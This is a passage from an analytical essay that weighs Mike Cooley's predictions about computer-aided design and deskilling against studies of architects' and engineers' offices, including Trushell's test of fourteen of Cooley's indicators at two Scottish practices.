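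The standard plans caused trouble whether or not anyone used a computer. Regional hospital boards ran their hospitals in different ways, so a plan that suited one board could be wrong for another. Nurses who reviewed one proposed department found that its preparation area allowed only one method of supplying sterile equipment. An architect told to use that plan would have faced the same restriction at a drawing board.

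The limits therefore came mainly from the policy and not from computing itself. The software may have made them stricter, since an architect can sketch an exception with a pencil but cannot select one from a fixed menu. By contrast, Lawson mentions that Ian Ritchie used a CAD system for a gallery at London's Natural History Museum and said he would not have attempted such complex forms without it. Harness moved the more interesting decisions in hospital design from the regions to the centre, which was closer to Cooley's real complaint than a loss of imagination would have been. The architects who drew up the standard departments still needed plenty of imagination.

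Cooley also made the system sound more important than it was. The government cut the programme back in 1975, after a review found that the buildings would cost more than conventional ones, and only two complete Harness hospitals were built, at Dudley and Stafford. Cooley was still writing about HARNESS in the present tense in 1987. The local authority architects whom employers had regarded as deskilled had probably used something else, because regional boards, not local authorities, built hospitals. Harness's successor, Nucleus, standardised only the planning and left the structure and cladding to each project's designers. By 1986 work had begun on more than fifty Nucleus schemes.

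### The case for CAD as a liberation

Llewelyn thought computers could add to a designer's experience. He told Rader and Wingert about sitting bridge engineers in front of a screen that showed the skeleton of a bridge. They could drive a 40-ton truck across it at twenty miles an hour and see which pier exceeded its safe limit. He said engineers with twenty or thirty years' experience could try out more problems in half an hour than they had met in their whole lives. But he did not think this could replace experience in young engineers. When Rader and Wingert asked where beginners would get it, he said there was no short cut and that "it has to be acquired".

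Tom Maver, who led the ABACUS research group at Strathclyde University, had the more radical aim of eventually letting the people who would use a building design it. He objected that how architects made decisions was "wholly implicit and personal", so those users could not check the decisions or see whose values had gone into them. In his scheme, the designer would at first propose a layout by intuition, the computer would work out its costs, areas and energy use, and the designer would revise it. At the CAD '76 conference, Maver asked whether designers should work towards a time when nobody needed their profession, or close ranks to protect their status. He associated the second course with Cooley.

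His group tested the idea by asking head teachers to design nursery schools with a program called PARTIAL. Working in groups, the teachers produced layouts that outside experts judged to be as good as those of professional architects. Lawson recalls an experiment by Robert Aish, apparently from the same work, in which a panel of nursery teachers rated the teachers' designs above the architects'. Aish (2016) writes in *Design Research and Design Participation* that one of the questions was whether completely untrained people could use such a program to design in a meaningful way.

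The teachers had never trained as architects, but they knew nursery schools very well. They thought of a room as "larger than" one they had worked in and had trouble with the sizes in square metres that the program required. They also made little use of the performance figures when revising their layouts. The experiment supports Maver's view that architects do not have a monopoly on design, but it also supports Cooley's respect for practical knowledge, because the teachers seem to have relied more on what they knew than on the computer's output.

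In a second trial, local residents designing a community centre had more difficulty. They could not calculate the floor areas, and an architect helped them to finish. Later work suggests that user participation spread slowly. In *User Participation in Design*, Tweed and Woolley (1992) observed that in many such projects professionals were merely presenting their ideas to clients. Maver and Petric (1999) conceded that new technology was not yet making Maver's approach inevitable.

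Cooley agreed with Llewelyn's aims, writing that Llewelyn had "so correctly asserted" that computers should help designers with creative work and not eliminate them. But he thought employers wanted something else. In industry, he said, draughtsmen would gradually disappear, and numerical control would also remove skilled work from the shop floor. He cited a 1979 report in *American Machinist* that put the mental age of the ideal operator of such equipment at 12.

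This answer concerns what employers do with computers and does not address Llewelyn's claim about what computers can do. Only studies of working offices could show which use was more common and whether designers there felt more or less creative. Cooley could, however, show that employers had a choice.

### Rosenbrock, Gossard and human-centred systems

Rosenbrock worked on control systems, such as those that keep the temperature and pressure in a chemical plant steady. These systems are hard to design because adjusting one thing usually disturbs another. Most researchers in the field wanted the engineer to type in the problem and let an algorithm find the best solution. Rosenbrock did not believe a single best solution existed, because speed, stability and resistance to disturbance have to be traded against each other.

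He developed a set of graphs called the inverse Nyquist array. Each main curve shows how one control loop behaves at different frequencies, and circles drawn along the curve show how strongly the other loops interfere with it. If a point on the curve lies 5 units from the centre of the graph, interference totalling 2 units produces a circle that stays clear of the centre, while 6 units produces one that covers it. If the circles stay clear of the centre at every frequency, the interference is weak enough for the engineer to judge stability one loop at a time, using a further test on each curve. The engineer can see how close the system is to becoming unstable and what might improve it, and then decides what to change.

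By 1979, according to Rosenbrock, the software was in widespread use. It met Cooley's requirement, because the engineer could intervene at every step. But Rosenbrock said that it gave the information that "an experienced user" wanted. It therefore depended on skill that users had acquired elsewhere, and did not resolve the question about beginners that Rader and Wingert had put to Llewelyn.

Cooley's other example came from the machine shop. Programming a numerically controlled machine tool normally meant describing the part and the cutter's path in symbolic commands. In his 1975 doctoral thesis at MIT, David Gossard worked on a method without these commands. A skilled machinist turned a crank or moved a joystick while watching the workpiece and cutter on a screen, and the system converted his movements into the program. Cooley called this "part programming by doing".

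Cooley complained that large corporations and funding bodies had shown no enthusiasm for the method, and put this down to an "entirely political judgement". He supported this claim with no costs, production times or comparison of finished parts. Firms may have wanted control over their machinists, but they may also have found symbolic programs easier to alter, or better for curved surfaces that are hard to follow by hand. Gossard's work shows that machine tools did not have to be programmed in the usual way. To show that firms rejected the method for political reasons, Cooley would have needed evidence that it was at least as good for their purposes.

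Rosenbrock offered another explanation of why alternatives disappear. During the war he had climbed streams in the Lushai Hills, on the border of India and Burma. After each fork he could turn back for a while, but soon he had gone too far. A climber who always took the right-hand branch may look down from the top and conclude that it was the only way up, though the left-hand one might have led somewhere better. Similarly, a technology may look superior because firms have invested in it for years. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have planned the outcome, so it is a weaker claim than Cooley's and easier to believe.

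By the mid-1980s Cooley was describing technology that used and extended people's skill as "human-centred", and the European research programme ESPRIT was funding an attempt to build it. Nine partners in three countries set out to design a computer-integrated manufacturing system. Danish teams were responsible for the CAD, German teams for planning and British teams for production. The European Economic Community contributed £3.8 million over three years, and Cooley's employer, the Greater London Enterprise Board, coordinated the work. In 1987 Cooley could describe the project's aims but had no results to report, so it had not yet shown that a factory could run on his approach.

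## What studies of CAD users found

The most direct test of Cooley's predictions took place in architects' offices, not engineering ones. In *The Effects of Computer Aided Draughting on Architectural Practice*, Trushell (1988) studied two Scottish practices that had bought computers. He compared what happened there with fourteen "indicators", changes that Cooley had said computer draughting would bring. Trushell took the list from Cooley's 1987 work, so it is not evidence of what Cooley predicted in 1972.

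### Fourteen predictions in two Scottish practices

Reiach and Hall, in Edinburgh, installed a system called RUCAPS in March 1979 at a cost of £90,000. Partners in the other practice, Baxter Clark and Paul, set up a separate firm in Glasgow called Computer Graphic Design. The firm used a system called GDS, mainly to draw schemes its clients had already designed.

| Cooley's indicator | Verdict | What Trushell found |
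|---|---|---|
| 1. Shifts or overtime to suit the computer | Confirmed | Longer days and shift work in both practices |
| 2. Systems centred on machines, not people | Confirmed | Working practices followed the machine's needs |
| 3. Standard routines limit creativity | Ambivalent | One system restricted architects, the other freed them |
| 4. The system overrides the designer's judgement | Confirmed in part | Depended on what the system could draw |
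| 5. Alienation from the work | Denied | No evidence of it |
| 6. Design loses touch with the real world | Denied | Architects still understood the practical effects |
| 7. Design skills fragment | Confirmed | Architects felt over-specialised |
| 8. Deskilling of design | Largely denied | Almost all design took place away from the computer |
| 9. Faster pace | Confirmed | Prompts on the screen hurried operators |
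| 10. More stress | Confirmed | Isolation, deadlines, noise and glare |
| 11. Loss of control over surroundings | Ambivalent | Depended on the office layout |
| 12. Job insecurity, especially for older men | Denied | No sign of it among designers |
| 13. Knowledge becomes obsolete | Confirmed | Architects lost touch with work they no longer did |
| 14. Proletarianisation and union militancy | Denied | No evidence at all |

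Trushell rejected the prediction of deskilling because the architects did so little of their designing on the computer. They lost their skill at drawing by hand, but they used the computer too little for it to have much effect on their other skills. When they did design on screen, they worked faster and had less time to reflect, and Trushell thought some of the results suffered. Cooley had warned of this in 1979, when he argued that computers would process figures faster but that quality would decline. Trushell's conclusion therefore has little bearing on offices where people design on screen all day, and the little evidence about such work favours Cooley.

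The conclusion about proletarianisation is also hard to apply elsewhere. Trushell acknowledged that architects in private practice did not generally belong to unions, whereas Cooley was writing mainly about employees of large engineering firms, who often did.

Trushell set out mainly to interview managers, and he showed drafts to his interviewees. Some objected to direct quotations, and words like "crisis" and "awkward" became "demands" and "complex". This kind of editing would probably leave findings about noise or working hours intact. But Trushell found no evidence of alienation or fears about jobs, and people have more reason to play those down.

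His most useful finding is that the two systems affected creativity in opposite ways. With RUCAPS, an architect defined each component, such as a door or a column, stored it in a library and then placed it on a grid. The library held about 4,500 components by the time of the study. RUCAPS resembled the Lego set to which Cooley compared HARNESS, except that Reiach and Hall's architects could add their own pieces. Their main difficulty was geometry, because RUCAPS could not draw a skewed grid and made curves out of short straight lines. GDS drew circles and skewed grids easily, so its users could draw shapes that architects working by hand sometimes avoided.

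Computer Graphic Design's staff had the more liberating software but the narrower job. They mostly drew what clients sent them, kept their opinions of it to themselves, and missed their visits to building sites. The partners' decision to sell draughting as a service separated drawing from designing more completely than anything in the software did. At Reiach and Hall, by contrast, partners and senior staff used the computer themselves.

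O'Connell and Spencer also found that architectural practices differed considerably in what CAD was "allowed to do". They suggested that a practice's use of CAD could almost serve as an ink-blot test of its style and beliefs.

### Shift work and the price of the machine

Both Scottish practices lengthened the working day to get more use out of the computer, as Cooley had predicted. Trushell cites a 1980 calculation by Reynolds that shows why they might have wanted to. A graphics terminal cost as much as employing two draughtsmen and needed one operator, so the firm was in effect paying for three people, and the operator had to produce as much as three draughtsmen. If a second operator used the same terminal in the evening, the firm would be paying for four people, and each operator would only have to produce twice as much as a draughtsman at a board.

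At Computer Graphic Design, some tasks took a third of the time they took by hand, and the firm expected new programs to make some of them six or seven times faster. These gains are far smaller than the twentyfold rise in decisions that Cooley's union reported, although the figures measure different things. Reynolds estimated that a threefold gain would only just have paid for a terminal used in a single shift.

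The firm at first had people work three-hour sessions at the screen, early in the morning and late in the evening, in exchange for a four-day week. It later kept this arrangement only for busy periods. A senior member of staff complained of getting up at half past four or getting home at ten, and senior staff seldom got the long weekends they were promised. After one seven-hour session, an operator felt too exhausted to drive home.

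The firm then cut the standard session to two and a half hours, and its total output did not fall. Most operators in the two practices became noticeably less efficient during long sessions, which supports Cooley's general point about fatigue. But managers responded by shortening turns at the screen, whereas Cooley had expected continuous work.

Trushell thought much of the pressure was unnecessary. He argued that the firms had already spent the purchase price and could not recover it, and that running costs were fairly small, so nobody had to work exceptionally hard to justify the machine. This is right only if no work is waiting, because a practice with a queue of paid drawings loses income when its computer stands idle, whatever the computer originally cost.

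Designers at a much larger employer had to wait for workstations. In *Productivity Linkages in Computer-Aided Design*, Harris describes research he and a colleague published in 1987 on an aerospace company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on CAD. About 1,500 designers had access to 300 workstations, though half the designers seldom used one. The 250 heaviest users averaged 27.8 hours a week at a workstation and another 3.5 hours waiting for one. Harris's calculations allow only 40 hours of use a week for each workstation, which suggests that the company did not run them through the night.

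Engineering employers' approach to shift work also differed from country to country. Kennedy (2002), in *Design Practice*, reviewed the main studies of CAD in drawing offices. According to his review, Baldry and Connolly found in 1986 that every company in their sample thought shift work inevitable. In 1989 Ian McLoughlin found more variation, with unions asking for high shift payments that managers were not always willing to make. Löwstedt found no shift work in Sweden. Lee compared Britain with Canada in 1992 and found that shifts were popular in Britain, while in Canada only certain technical staff worked them. Canadian engineers were scarce and powerful, and managers did not raise the subject for fear of antagonising them.

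These findings support Cooley's view that expensive machines gave employers a reason to want shift work. Whether employers could introduce it depended on how easily they could replace their staff and what the staff would accept.

### Which decisions the computer took

Rader and Wingert were interested in how CAD changed the work itself. They quoted a 1977 world survey, which found that in a CAD system "the lower-level decisions are made by the algorithms in the machine". In the earlier bracket example, a program might choose the plate's thickness while the designer still decided where to put the pump.

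Rader and Wingert thought the effect of CAD depended on how a firm had organised design beforehand. Designers who had made both higher-level and lower-level decisions no longer had time to consider them together. Where a firm had already divided the work, CAD greatly reduced the value of the lower-level part. On this view, detail draughtsmen had more to lose than senior designers.

The two researchers conducted only 14 interviews about changes in skill, and they declined to present the results in detail because they could not separate the effects of CAD from differences between firms. They described two general tendencies. Designers were used to planning and correcting as they drew, but the cost of the equipment pushed them to plan before they sat down at the screen. Departments were also supposed to work from the same stored model, so each had to finish its step before the next could begin.

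Rader and Wingert also thought interactive graphics could intensify work, since the steps followed one another more quickly and menus presented more information at once. People in the firms often told them that work had become more abstract. Designers also cared whether they could write their own small programs, and in one firm they could not.

This is fairly good evidence that CAD could change how designers worked even if their managers did not time them, but weaker evidence of Taylorism in Rader and Wingert's narrower sense. They concluded that how a company organised its work had "a strong, modifying effect".

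Martin Bell, a researcher at Sussex University, said that when a new technology replaced an old one, firms tended at first to keep their old division of skills. Early computers were unreliable, so it made sense to keep people who could work without them. As firms came to trust the machines, they adapted the skills to the new technology. If Bell was right, a study done soon after a firm bought CAD could easily miss later deskilling.

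Rader and Wingert cited figures from a 1978 German study by Werner Dostal of how computing had changed white-collar jobs. Education requirements had risen in 1,063 jobs and experience requirements in 1,467, while each had fallen in fewer than a hundred. Mental strain had risen in 4,217 jobs and fallen in fewer than half as many. The survey covered computing in general, not CAD, and the rise in education requirements affected only about one job in a thousand in the industries concerned. But the results suggest that a job can become more skilled and more exhausting at the same time, so evidence for Cooley's claim about intensification does not necessarily support his claim about deskilling.

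### Skill and supervision in engineering offices

The studies of engineers that Kennedy reviewed found little deskilling. Baldry and Connolly were the most sympathetic to Cooley, but their findings mainly supported his argument about fragmentation. Firms often put CAD equipment in a separate, dark, air-conditioned room, which broke up the social life of the drawing office. Shift work also separated colleagues by putting them on different hours.

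McLoughlin found that firms did not always isolate the equipment. One put it in the main drawing office so that CAD would become part of ordinary design work sooner. Another worried that a separate group of skilled CAD users might use their expertise as a bargaining counter. That employer was concerned about control, as Cooley would have expected, but it feared that CAD would make some of its staff more powerful.

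McLoughlin concluded that CAD changed what people needed to know to draw but did not greatly change the engineering knowledge they needed. He also found that some draughting staff now understood their work better than their supervisors did. Lee found that managers neither intended to use the technology to deskill engineers nor did so in practice. These results count against the claim that control moved from designers to management, at least in the first years after a firm installed CAD.

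Kennedy, a mechanical engineer, disliked the whole approach. He complained that sociologists treated drawings as the only product of design and that unions had sponsored the studies. If unions did sponsor them, the lack of evidence for deskilling is more persuasive, because such evidence would have helped the unions' case.

His own research supports the same view. He interviewed 28 people in Britain and Australia, looking especially for older designers who remembered working without CAD, and concluded that designers had gained control over their equipment. But all the designers he interviewed had permanent jobs, so he would have missed anyone whom CAD had driven out of the occupation.

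Harris found stronger support for Cooley on fragmentation. Among the heavy users at the aerospace company, more than 60 per cent of those who did any three-dimensional modelling spent at least four-fifths of their time on it. Nearly 40 per cent of those who checked designs against their specifications spent at least four-fifths of their time checking. Harris did not measure how specialised these people had been before CAD, so he could not show that CAD had caused the specialisation.

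The designers also complained that their work had suffered because they were too isolated from supervisors and senior colleagues. At the drawing board, they had been used to frequent informal advice. Designers who rarely talk to experienced colleagues have fewer chances to acquire tacit skill. But CAD work still required training. The designers estimated that it took an average of 9.4 months of formal training and practice to become reasonably proficient.

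### What employers wanted and what they got

The best available evidence of why British engineering firms bought CAD is a 1982 study by Arnold and Senker, summarised in Clegg's *Implementing computer aided design in small businesses* (1992). In eight of the study's 26 cases, the firm wanted to shorten lead times or meet a threat to its viability. In five, it wanted to cope with complex designs or make design more flexible. Four firms wanted to rely less on contract draughtsmen or make up for a shortage of skill, and the other nine were experimenting or had no clear motive.

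Control over designers is not among these categories, though managers might not have volunteered it as a reason. The figures also suggest that the shortage of draughtsmen, which Sabin had emphasised, was only one of several motives.

Arnold and Senker found, however, that firms had justified the cost of most systems by the draughting labour they would save. The firms had little evidence that this was the most productive use of CAD, but labour savings were easier to quantify than improvements in design. A firm could therefore buy CAD to win orders and still judge its success by how few draughtsmen it needed. This supports Cooley's emphasis on cheaper labour more than his emphasis on control.

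Simmonds and Senker, in *The implications of CAD for skills and training in electrical engineering*, followed CAD users in British electrical engineering from 1981 to 1988. By 1988, more than half of British engineering establishments had invested in CAD. A few large, experienced users had made it part of an integrated business system, but most firms had struggled to get significant benefits from it. Tech Monitor reported on a study for the Engineering Industry Training Board that reached similar conclusions. That study found no significant gains in productivity and blamed senior managers for not understanding what CAD could do. Both studies came from the same unit at Sussex University, so they are not fully independent.

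Clegg, a management consultant, had a similar experience with his clients. Of 20 CAD projects in two years, only two had reached a high level of integration with the rest of the business. Ten worked satisfactorily at a lower level, seven were in difficulty and one client had given up. Clegg also cites Kaplinsky's point that no firm could calculate the benefits of CAD in advance, because the benefits would depend on how well the firm reorganised its design work.

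McLoughlin (1990), in *Management, Work Organisation and Cad*, blamed many of these problems on managers who held to traditional assumptions about organising and controlling work. He suggested that job design and supervision might need a more "human-centred" approach. *Computer-Aided Design, Work Organization, and the Integrated Factory* (1989), which drew on Australian experience, also treated human-centred systems as an important opportunity. But it argued that firms used CAD in too many ways for any simple theory to specify how they had to organise the work. Human-centred design, Cooley's remedy, therefore appealed to researchers who did not accept that CAD had to lead to deskilling. They had reasons to think it would work better, but they did not yet have a comparison showing that it did.

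### What became of the draughtsman

Computers reduced the number of people needed to produce drawings, but they did not directly cause redundancies at the two Scottish practices. Trushell still expected the traditional architectural technician to disappear. Reiach and Hall found it more efficient for architects to use the computer themselves than to pass their designs to someone else. Senior staff at Computer Graphic Design had at first wanted technicians to operate the machine, but at least one changed his mind because clients' information was often so poor that only an architect could make sense of it.

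Drawing and designing came back together in some offices, the opposite of what one would expect from Braverman's theory. The architects who remained did more of the whole job, while the technicians lost their separate role. Trushell found no insecurity among designers, but those who drew up other people's designs had the most to fear.

The change could happen without dismissals. Dostal found that computing removed existing jobs less often than it let firms leave posts unfilled when people left. Interviews with current staff alone therefore miss the people a firm would otherwise have hired. None of these studies followed draughtsmen nationwide, so they cannot show how quickly the occupation shrank or what former draughtsmen did next.

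The gloomiest forecasts were wrong about overall employment. Rader and Wingert reported predictions that microelectronics would leave about four million people unemployed in Britain by the end of the century, but the number in 2000 was less than half that. Cooley's narrower prediction, that draughtsmen would gradually disappear from industry, fits the evidence better. By 2002, according to Kennedy, designers were more likely to belong to project teams than to large, separate design departments. Firms that no longer needed juniors to trace and alter drawings had also lost one of the ways beginners used to learn the work.
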